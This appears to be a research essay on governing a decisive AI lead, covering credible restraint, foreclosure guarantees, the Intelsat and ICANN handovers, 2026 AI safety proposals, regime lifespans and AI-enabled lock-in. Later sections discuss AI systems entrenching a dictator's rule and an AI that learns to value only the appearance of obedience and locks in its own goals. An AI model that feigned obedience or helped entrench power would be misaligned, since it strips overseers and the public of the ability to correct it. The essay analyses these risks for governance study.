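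An AI enforcement body could resemble either. If it only finds and closes dangerous projects, it will need someone to approve its funding every year. But the holder of a decisive lead would own the most productive technology in the world, and could pay for enforcement from the profits without anyone's approval. This is a reason to keep the inspectors separate from whoever sells the AI, and to fund them from budgets that several countries have to renew.

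It also matters whether the weaker side keeps its own forces. The members of the Delian League gave up their fleets and many Indian rulers gave up control of their defence, after which refusing became very dangerous. France and the United States kept their navies and were able to refuse for decades. An AI enforcer that worked as intended would take away much of the weaker side's ability to refuse.

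The British campaign is still good evidence that a dominant power can use its position for sixty years for a purpose that mostly benefits foreigners. But it stayed limited partly because ships could not control what happened on land, so Britain needed Brazil's own officials to end the slave trade there. AI inspectors would have to work inside other countries from the start. If the holder's systems could find and disable a data centre anywhere without local help, the holder would have a reach that the navy never had.

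## Can the holder limit itself or hand control over?

If nothing outside the holder of a decisive AI lead could limit its power, the holder would have to limit itself. It has a selfish reason to try, because rivals that expect such a lead to destroy them may attack before the holder gains it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. They call such a threat "trampling" and the strategy of convincingly ruling it out "restraint".

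The promise is narrow enough that a country might keep it while continuing to disable foreign AI projects, as long as it left every foreign government in place. Whether a leader keeps its promise is also separate from whether rivals believe it. Patell and Guest focus mainly on belief, because rivals decide whether to attack based on what they believe.

### When a rival waits and when it attacks

An example with invented numbers shows how much reassurance a rival might need. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 0.5 chance that the leader gets it if it is possible, and a 0.2 chance that a leader who got it would use it to trample the rival. The rival would lose 100 if trampled and 5 if it attacked now. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 3, so it waits. If it comes to think there is a 0.5 chance that a leader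 with the advantage would trample it, the expected loss rises to 7.5 and it attacks.

The rival attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above one in three. The leader therefore doesn't have to prove that it is harmless. If it can lower the rival's estimate from 0.5 to 0.3, the rival's expected loss falls to 4.5 and there is no war. Patell and Guest are hopeful about restraint largely for this reason, since they think real governments will be unsure about all three chances. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the leader would get it, it would attack unless it put the chance of being trampled at 5% or less.

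The example assumes that an attack always works. If it worked only half the time, the rival would lose 5 by attacking and still face half of the expected loss from waiting. If waiting has an expected loss of 7.5, attacking has one of 8.75, so the rival would do better to wait. This supports Frelinger and Mueller's case for making AI projects harder to destroy.

### Why a promise loses value

Patell and Guest describe two difficulties that a decisive advantage makes much worse. The first, the power shift problem, is that a promise made now has to bind a country that will be far stronger later. Suppose the United States would lose $1 trillion, about 3% of its current annual output, by breaking its word. If AI made its economy a hundred times larger, it would produce $1 trillion in about three hours. Past conduct also becomes weaker evidence, because a country that behaves well while others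 can resist may behave differently when they can't.

The type shift problem is that the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Standard models of signalling between states assume that each state has a fixed "type", here how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage. In a version where a restrained leader can turn aggressive, Patell and Guest find that the rival waits only if the chance of that shift is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from being trampled. With the numbers above, that limit is 5%. Rivals may also expect leaders to become more aggressive as dominance gets closer, and no official has a record of handling such power to reassure them.

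Suppose each newly elected American government has an independent 0.2 chance of being willing to trample, and the rival's other estimates stay the same. The expected loss is 3 over one government and 5.4 over two, because the chance that at least one of the two is willing is 0.36. A rival that would wait through one government would attack if it expected the advantage to last through two. If it expected to catch up during the first, it could wait, so a promise that lasts only a few years may be enough.

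### Four ways to pay for a promise

A leader can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest use a standard classification that sorts these costs by when the leader incurs them and whether their size depends on what the leader does afterwards.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
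| Sunk | Now | No | Scrapping expensive weapons |
| Installment | Later, often every year | No | Paying for permanent foreign inspections |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it gets something back if it keeps the promise | A deposit with another country |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint because an aggressive leader has more reason to accept them than a restrained one. Suppose either kind of leader would lose 5 in a war, and an aggressive one would gain 100 from dominance. A restrained leader would give up as much as 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 105, because it would get both peace and the chance to dominate later. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Installment costs fail in the same way, since both kinds of leader must bear them whatever they do.

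Tying hands can work if the penalty is larger than the gain, which means at least 100 in this example. An aggressive leader would then keep the promise too, although the rival still couldn't tell which kind of leader it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they benefit from it. Foreign governments punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate next time, but a country with a decisive advantage may not need their cooperation. The victorious powers in Ikenberry's account accepted limits partly because they expected to decline, and a country with a decisive advantage would not expect that.

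Some reputational cost would remain, because most leaders would presumably rather be admired than rule the world as tyrants. Patell and Guest doubt that this cost is enough by itself. They are more hopeful about reducible costs, which don't depend on people becoming outraged at the right time.

### Removing the option

The leader might instead make it impossible, even for itself, to dominate other countries. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader could build AI that lacks the abilities needed for domination, or AI that has them but refuses to use them even when its operator asks.

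One way to attempt the second is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification. The United States has already promised such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Rivals could learn something about American intentions from the specification, even if Americans could get around it. It is much weaker as a guarantee, because developers can't yet make models follow their specifications reliably, and anyone who has the weights, as the holder does, can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse.

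Rivals would also have to verify that the AI systems they had heard about were safe for them and that there were no others. Checking for hidden systems could require foreign inspectors to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. The US government would worry that inspectors might learn how to build better AI, much as Soviet leaders feared what inspectors would see under the Baruch Plan. Special hardware might one day let chips enforce some limits themselves, but that hardware could take several years to develop.

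Even a perfectly verified model leaves two gaps. It might refuse to design a weapon but still invent a material or manufacturing method that engineers could use to make one. It might also help build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass the guarantee on to the next, but this would make AI harder to correct if its goals turned out to be wrong. A technique that could make AI systems respect sovereignty permanently could also be used to make them obey a dictator permanently.

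A strict rule that the AI must respect other countries' sovereignty would prevent much of the policing that the lead was meant to make possible. For example, the AI would refuse to help sabotage a data centre in another country, because that would violate the country's sovereignty. A holder that wanted to keep stopping rivals by force would need an exception to the rule, and the people who wrote the exception would decide how far the holder's power went.

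### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest discuss three more speculative mechanisms. The first is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then to attack. The United States could avoid this problem by housing a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them over the internet for as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

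The deposit would have to be very large to matter to a country that AI had made enormously rich. Patell and Guest suggest historical artefacts, because AI can't make more of them, but a government bent on dominance seems very unlikely to give it up to save them. The leader might also take the deposit back by force. To prevent this, the host would have to be ready to destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, and the leader would then have to strike the host and its main victim at the same time. A host with that much of the world's computing power would also be a tempting target for everyone else.

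The second mechanism, from the engineer Eric Drexler, is the "active shield", a weapon built so that it can fire only in response to an attack. Governments already fit nuclear weapons with locks that prevent an officer from using them without authorisation, but these locks do not restrain the government itself. Rivals would have to be sure that the leader couldn't remove the constraint and that shields made up most of its arsenal. The shield would also have to identify attacks correctly, even if the leader faked one to unlock its weapons or an enemy hid a real one to keep them locked.

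A simpler constraint would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace, which requires only that the missile track its location. The leader could also supply its rivals with shields, which would protect them but be no use for attacking anyone. The rivals would probably suspect that the leader had kept a way to switch the shields off, and the leader would find it hard to prove otherwise.

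The third mechanism is automatic degradation. If sensors detected an American first strike, they would trigger the destruction or locking of important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. A participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote.

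Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. The procedure worked as intended, but governments still had to choose whether to enforce the sanctions. A switch that cut the power directly would not depend on that choice, which makes it more convincing but also more dangerous. An enemy could fake evidence of an American attack to trigger the switch and disarm the United States. The United States could also build new data centres that the switch didn't reach.

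Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept any of these three today, and they don't claim that it should. Chips held abroad seem the most practical, since companies already use distant data centres. But the leader would have to send them before its lead became decisive, because afterwards it would have little reason to.

### Restraint through American institutions

Congress could make a sudden attack harder without any new technology. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, but some wordings might not cover an attack by AI systems. For example, a bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. An attack by AI systems that took one afternoon might meet neither condition.

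Secret operations are a larger gap. The president normally must tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and he can extend that restriction after 180 days. He can also act first and inform the committees later, "in a timely fashion". Presidents and Congress have disputed what that means, and Congress could replace the phrase with a fixed number of days.

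The government could also appoint officials known for caution, publish its rules for using military AI, and give legislators fuller reports on AI-designed weapons. These measures are easy to adopt, and several together might shift a rival's estimate a little. They might also backfire, because suddenly announcing strict rules for AI superweapons would make other countries wonder whether the government had some. And they restrain a president only while Congress is willing to defend them, which it often wasn't under the 2001 authorisation to use force.

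### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

The United States has twice given up a dominant position in a global communications system. In the first case, Congress provided in 1962 for a private company, Comsat, to represent the country in international satellite communications. In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded the organisation that became Intelsat. Comsat managed the satellites and began with 61% of the ownership and votes. Under the interim agreement, its share could not fall below half, however many countries joined.

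The other members accepted this partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement committed them to negotiate a permanent arrangement, with a target start of 1970. The negotiations ran late, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It tied each member's ownership share to its use of the system and capped any member's vote at 40%. An international staff took over management from Comsat by the end of the 1970s, and Comsat's share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

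America's partners had leverage because a telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end. Outside the United States, governments usually owned the telephone network, so Comsat could not sell a call to Paris without French cooperation. The members also paid for the satellites, and the United States wanted a single worldwide system quickly.

Washington didn't share everything. It was still the only Western power able to launch large communications satellites. When France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie satellite, it insisted that they use the satellite only for experiments, to protect Intelsat from competition. This gave France a strong argument for an independent European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. Intelsat's members had also agreed to a mild, shared restriction on rivals, under which they had to consult the organisation before setting up separate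 international systems that might harm it financially. In 1984 Ronald Reagan decided that private competitors were in the national interest, and the United States began to license them.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will accept a smaller share when it needs its partners and has agreed in advance to renegotiate. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. But the most important difference between a decisive AI lead and Comsat's lead in satellite communications is that the holder of the AI lead would not need partners to make its technology useful.

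### The end of American oversight of internet names

The second case is the internet's naming system, which turns addresses such as example.org into the numbers that computers use. A short file at the top of the system, called the root zone, lists every ending, such as .org or .fr, and the machines responsible for it. Whoever controls this file could in theory make every .fr address unreachable. From 1998, ICANN, a nonprofit in California, coordinated the system under agreements with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve each change to the file.

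The Clinton administration planned to give up this role by the autumn of 2000. It didn't, and in 2005 the Bush administration announced that the United States would keep it. The Obama administration reversed that decision in 2014. It asked ICANN to organise a plan for the handover, and said it would reject any that put governments or an intergovernmental body in charge. Congress blocked spending on the transfer for a time. In the last days of September 2016, four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired that night.

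A country therefore changed its aims over a fairly minor power at least twice in sixteen years. Patell and Guest's type shift problem would lead a rival to expect such changes. In this case, the second change was towards restraint.

The government could give up the power easily because it was worth little. In practice officials mostly checked that ICANN had followed its procedures. If they had deleted an enemy's addresses, network operators elsewhere could have switched to a different file, since they followed the official one by choice. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, keeping the role was also embarrassing and helped governments that wanted the United Nations to take over. The government also had a successor in ICANN, which had been doing the daily work for almost eighteen years.

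ICANN is still a Californian organisation under American law, and no group of governments took command of it. More people can now block its decisions, because its new rules let groups representing companies, technical experts, users and governments act together to reject its budget or remove its board. A body that inspected AI projects might prepare for a similar transfer by doing the routine work for years under the leader's supervision. But the leader would find control over such a body harder to give up than control over a list of names, because a system for finding and blocking AI projects is very valuable to whoever controls it alone.

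### What governments proposed in 2026

The main international proposals of 2026 mostly concern testing, standards and information sharing. None would place a capability to stop rivals under shared command.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has advanced the furthest. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on November 9 with the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. French President Emmanuel Macron later put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

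The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for loss of control, and a public collection of results that aren't sensitive. They also promise early warnings of serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers agree to set up ways to interrupt their own systems. This is the closest the Call comes to a means of stopping AI, and it leaves developers in control of the interruption. The signatories will only study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The declaration is non-binding, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, expects it to fail unless regulators follow up.

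In a video message reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron argued for a stronger measure, requiring companies to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets. Many governments could apply that pressure together, and it might work on a company that needs foreign customers. It would have much less effect on a state that kept its best AI for its own use.

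The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check on them, and AI serves the public good. It proposes no joint force or inspectorate, and no shared authority to shut down a project. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world can't wait for the summit before acting. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold in the year before the summit.

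The UN proposal is at an even earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). At the close of the summit, he described this as a call to "begin discussions". The framework would cover testing, safeguards, transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The summit's organisers wanted principles that each country could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

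The United Nations has nothing today that could take control of such a capability. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Guterres listed the three parts of its AI work: a forum for governments, a panel of 40 scientific experts, and help for countries that lack computing power and training.

A statement that 20 countries issued in September comes somewhat closer. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). Such a body could tell everyone that one country was pulling ahead, but governments would then have to decide for themselves how to respond. On the same day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme"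 to control AI. He also posted that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reports. That offers little assurance to a foreign government worried about type shift, because his term ends in January 2029.

The proposals could still make later promises easier to believe. Nearly all of Patell and Guest's stronger mechanisms require rivals to check what an AI system can do and how its owner has constrained it. Evaluators would be better at this after several years of testing models to common standards. But they would be testing only the models that developers showed them, and a rival deciding whether to attack would also want to know about any others.

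## How long such arrangements last, and what AI would change

A body that stops dangerous AI projects might have to last for decades, until someone learns to build safe ones. A dictator who took over its powers might want to rule for much longer. Data on how long empires, constitutions and international organisations survive give some reason to fear that the body would end too soon. The data are more reassuring about the dictator, since very few regimes have lasted a thousand years. But past regimes had outside rivals and depended on people to carry out their orders, and AI could change both.

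### Empires and states

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) studied 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, which reprints the data. The shortest, in Central Asia, lasted about 30 years, and the longest, Elam in what is now Iran, lasted about 1,000. The lifespans fit an exponential distribution, which suggests that an empire's chance of collapsing in any given year did not depend on its age.

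*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) tested this on 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found the same pattern, with a mean lifespan of 298 years. At that rate, about six of the 168 should have lasted at least a thousand years, and five did. Many collapsed with little warning. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their greatest size and stayed there until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank somewhat first.

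In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues instead report that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to persist for millennia. They examined 324 pre-modern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and in an article on the website Resilience they contrast this with the earlier study's much smaller set of empires. But Ciliberti's larger set also fits a constant risk, so the difference in findings may come from how each team dates the beginning and end of a state.

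Those dates depend partly on definitions. Arbesman's list gives Rome 400 years. Ciliberti's gives it more than a thousand, but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. In the strictest version of the data that Scheffer's team used, a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years, according to CSER, a research centre at Cambridge.

### Constitutions and international organisations

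Written constitutions have had much shorter lives. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) gives a mean lifespan of 17 years across all countries since 1789. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they report that half last more than 19 years, a figure that is presumably higher because it allows for constitutions still in force. They consider ambitious presidents and prime ministers a principal threat, and find that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions.

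Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, according to a paper by Ginsburg and Melton that The Local describes. Norway's has lasted since 1814, which they credit mainly to how easy it is to amend. Members of parliament propose an amendment after one election and vote on it only after the next, so voters have a say in between. The end of a constitution is often less dramatic than the end of an empire. France, for example, has survived as a country through more than a dozen constitutions since 1791.

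Governments founded 561 international organisations between 1815 and 2005, counting only those with at least three member states and a permanent office. Of these, 218 (39%) no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, but that figure leaves out the survivors, which include 11 of the 24 founded before 1900. Governments replaced 61 of the 218 with a successor, dissolved 58 outright, merged 40 into other bodies and let 48 fall into disuse.

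Only four ended because their founding treaties expired. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, whose treaty expired in 2002 after fifty years, when the European Union took over its work. So there is little experience with the kind of fixed end date that Forethought proposes for an AI project.

In *What Kills International Organizations?*, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies outside shocks as a leading reason international organisations end. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended. Large ones are more likely to survive, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 major organisations that have ended since 1815. Organisations that have global membership or do technical work also tend to last longer, whereas security organisations tend to disappear when relations between the great powers break down. An AI inspectorate would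 do technical work, but for a security purpose. A crisis between the United States and China could therefore destroy it just when both countries most needed someone to check on the other's AI.

### American primacy after 1991

The United States has been the leading power since the Soviet Union broke up, which makes it the best modern example of a hegemon. Many scholars in the 1990s expected its dominance to be brief. Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne, among others, thought other large countries would build up their forces or ally against it, as European states had done against Napoleon.

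In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance would be durable and peaceful. The United States was so far ahead that no likely alliance could match it, particularly since allies combine their forces badly. Two oceans also separated it from the other great powers, so a country that tried to catch up would alarm its own neighbours first. He thought the main danger was that Americans would lose interest in the rest of the world.

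Monteiro avoids the word "stability" in *Unrest Assured* because scholars have used it to mean durability, peace or both. Separating the two meanings is useful because American dominance lasted through the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan but did not prevent them.

Thirty-five years after the Soviet collapse, no alliance of great powers has formed to match the United States, as Wohlforth predicted. But China has grown strong without an alliance. Its economy grew from about a tenth the size of America's in 1999 to more than half today. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) notes that China had almost no computer industry of its own in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips. The article argues that a rival can influence world affairs without the best technology, as long as it has enough technology that works well enough. Chinese AI models that are six to twelve months behind American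 ones might well meet that standard.

Thirty-five years is too short to settle the argument. Assuming a constant risk of ending, 85% of orders of this kind would last 35 years if their average lifespan were 220 years, and half would even if the average were only 50.

### What a constant risk adds up to

If a regime has the same chance of ending every year and lasts *T* years on average, its chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*). The table applies this formula to the two averages for empires, then shows the results if the yearly risk implied by Arbesman's average were ten or a hundred times lower.

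| Mean life | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 years (Arbesman) | 0.45% | 63% | 1% | Practically none |
| 298 years (Ciliberti) | 0.34% | 71% | 3.5% | Practically none |
| 2,200 years (tenth of the risk) | 0.045% | 96% | 63% | 1% |
| 22,000 years (hundredth of the risk) | 0.0045% | 99.5% | 96% | 63% |

Cutting the yearly risk tenfold from one in 220 makes a regime about sixty times as likely to last a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to fall much further, to about one in 1.4 million.

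By the same formula, a body that polices AI has an 80% chance of lasting fifty years if its risk of ending is like an empire's, but only 5% if it is like a constitution's. Supporters of a long halt should probably worry about the body ending too early at least as much as about it becoming permanent.

We can't infer from these figures how long a world government would last, because there has never been one. Every past empire had neighbours and a world government would have none, so using the average empire as a guide assumes that having neighbours doesn't affect how long a government lasts. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* reports that the effective number of separate political units, weighted by area, has fallen from close to a million to 24 over five thousand years. If that trend continued, it would reach a single unit around the year 4000.

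Past averages are also a poor guide to very long periods if AI has even a small chance of changing the odds. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI leaves a regime's yearly risk of ending at one in 220, and a 10% chance that it cuts that risk a hundredfold. The chance of the regime lasting a thousand years is then about 10.5%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the case in which AI cuts the risk. Someone can therefore believe that AI will probably make no difference and still think a permanent regime is a serious risk.

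### Which causes of collapse AI could remove

Rulers die, and the struggle to replace them can bring down a regime. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* finds that half of Chinese emperors' reigns from 221 BC to 1911 ended within ten years, and that the risk of a reign ending did not change with the emperor's time in office. At that rate, a thousand years would include about 69 successions. If each had a 1% chance of destroying the regime, the regime would have a 50% chance of surviving them all, but a 5% risk per succession would reduce that chance to 3%.

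AI could greatly reduce this risk, either by helping extend the ruler's life or by continuing to pursue the ruler's goals after the ruler dies. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes the second possibility, in which an AI keeps control of the army and the surveillance system long after the dictator's death. The ruler would have to be willing to hand over that much control, and many dictators have been reluctant even to name an heir.

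Disloyal subordinates are a related danger. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently. Some died fighting foreign enemies, but their own soldiers killed many others. An army of machines that obeyed reliably would remove that threat and the ruler's need for human supporters in general. The ruler would still need to trust whoever maintained and updated the machines, unless AI did that work too.

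Rulers also often don't know who opposes them, because people hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent. A government could use AI to read everyone's messages and track who meets whom, which would make it much harder to organise a rebellion. But a well-informed regime can still fall. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and even more informers in a country of 16 million people. They reported widespread discontent in 1989, and the government fell anyway, partly because Moscow would not send troops to save it. A dictator who punished bad news, or preferred not to believe it, could likewise fall despite having an AI adviser.

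A decisive lead would by definition remove outside rivals while it lasted, but this might prolong the leader's rule less than expected. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of farming societies in which other states annexed about 70% of states and internal crises destroyed the rest. If these were separate, constant risks, removing annexation would raise a mean life of 220 years to about 730 and give a state a 26% chance of reaching a thousand. But in the simulation, the largest empires had few rivals able to invade them and did not live correspondingly longer. They all collapsed from internal crises, because the number of people who expected high positions outgrew the number of positions.

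That mechanism applies to farming societies with a large landed elite, and a state run by AI might need hardly any elite. Still, the simulation is a reason not to assume that a regime that escapes one cause of collapse will last until the next ordinary disaster, since it may already have been heading for another crisis.

Economic decline would probably matter less to a ruler who had AI and no rivals. Soviet leaders cared about falling behind partly because they had to compete with the West. A world dictator could tolerate decades of stagnation as long as the economy still supplied the police and the machines. AI could also keep production going when workers had no reason to work hard.

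### Caplan on a world with no outside

Before the current AI boom, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian rule would last longer without outsiders. In a passage from his chapter, posted on Econlib (2005), he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes ended early by accident or because such regimes cannot last. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, though their communist parties stayed in power. This suggests that succession can change a regime's character without ending it.

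Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in it. It can shield them from foreign ideas, but then it will learn less from other countries and fall behind. If it lets the ideas in, its future leaders may lose their faith. A regime faces this dilemma only while it competes with freer countries. Under a world government, it could isolate its successors without falling behind anyone, so Caplan regards movement towards world government as the great political danger. He regards anything that solves the problem of succession as the great technological danger, and the AI that 80,000 Hours describes would solve it.

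A reader of Caplan's post reasonably objected that would-be despots often use a foreign enemy as an excuse to seize extra powers, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. But rebels, terrorists or secret AI projects could provide a similar excuse.

Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. The two estimates are close, because 5% spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century. Both are guesses, and Caplan made his before anyone had built AI that could do much of a government's work.

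### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

Physicist Jess Riedel's definition of lock-in builds on Bostrom's idea of a singleton. As *What is lock-in* summarises it, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argue that this would be technically feasible. They think an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

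The argument starts with storage. A human institution passes its aims on through people, who forget, reinterpret and die. A digital record can stay the same indefinitely if somebody keeps several copies and regularly repairs any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption every year, a single copy has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years unchanged. With three copies and yearly repairs, the chance rises to 99.7%, and with five, the record has about a 99% chance of surviving a million years. These figures assume that errors strike each copy independently, but a hacker or a shared design fault could corrupt several copies at once.

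A written statement of goals would still be open to interpretation in unexpected situations, so the institution could store AI systems, or detailed simulations of human minds, that understood what its founders wanted. It could consult a fresh copy of the stored original about each new situation, so the values would not drift through years of experience. Loyal AI systems would do the institution's work and check one another for faults. Its dominance would protect it from human enemies, and widely separated backups from natural disasters.

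The argument is about whether lock-in is possible, not whether anyone will attempt it. The institution could leave most of life alone, so lock-in could preserve either a liberal constitution or a dictator's whims.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The claim about storage seems solid to me, but it is much harder to judge whether AI systems will reliably act on what is stored.

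### What could break a locked-in regime

Error correction preserves whatever the founders put in, including their mistakes. If they trained an AI to value obedience but it learned to value the appearance of obedience, every backup would have the same fault, and copies checking one another would not detect it. The founders might discover the problem only when the AI had become too powerful to correct. Their rule would then end, but the AI's own goals might be locked in instead.

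Drift is harder to prevent in a working AI than in a stored file. The regime's AI has to learn about new weapons, ideas and kinds of crime, and learning changes it. A regime could limit this by returning to its original copies, but a copy from 2050 might police society poorly in 2550. It would first have to learn five centuries of history from other systems, which could mislead it.

The rulers could also split before they locked anything in, as in Cederborg's scenarios, because each would know that losing an argument about the regime's goals would be permanent. They could divide the AI's loyalty among themselves, but that would recreate the rivalries that brought down earlier regimes. A single dictator would avoid this problem but would first have to get rid of his allies.

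New technology could surprise the regime. For example, somebody might find a way to hide communications from its sensors, or a colony in another star system might develop beyond its reach. Orders would take years to arrive there, though the regime could send loyal AI systems with the colonists. It could also restrict research, which would slow progress. With no rivals, it might accept slower progress for a very long time. Technological surprise is therefore a better reason for hope in a world of several powers than in a world with one.

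Finally, the people who set up an order can provide for change. They could require a vote every twenty years on whether to continue it, preserve the ability of several parties to withdraw, or build AI that refuses to help any government cancel an election. Those rules would need protection, since a ruler who wanted to stay would start by abolishing them. Founders who want later generations to be able to change the order therefore still have to lock in at least the procedure for changing it.

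### Why a good order may be less durable than a bad one

A good order usually gives people ways to end it. Voters can replace its leaders, members can leave, and courts can take away its powers. A bad order can use AI to prevent all of this. If each kind can turn into the other, the one that is harder to end will eventually be in place most of the time, even if the good one came first.

Suppose a democratic world order has a 0.2% chance each year of turning into a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 0.02% chance each year of becoming democratic. If the world starts out democratic, it has an 82% chance of being democratic after a century but only a 19% chance after a thousand years. In the long run, it would be democratic about 9% of the time. These numbers are invented, but dictatorship would prevail most of the time in the long run under any numbers that make it less likely to change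 than democracy.

AI could also protect a good order by exposing plots against it or refusing to carry out illegal commands. If such safeguards cut the yearly risk of dictatorship from 0.2% to 0.01%, the world would be democratic about two-thirds of the time in the long run. Most people would presumably want better odds before creating a world government that nobody outside it could overthrow.

A temporary arrangement is less likely to become a dictatorship because it is exposed to the risk for less time. At the original risk of 0.2% a year, a democratic body that policed AI for thirty years and then gave up its powers would have about a 6% chance of turning into a dictatorship first. However, the body would have to be able to give up its powers on time, and its members would have a good reason to renew them if dangerous AI had become easier to build by then.
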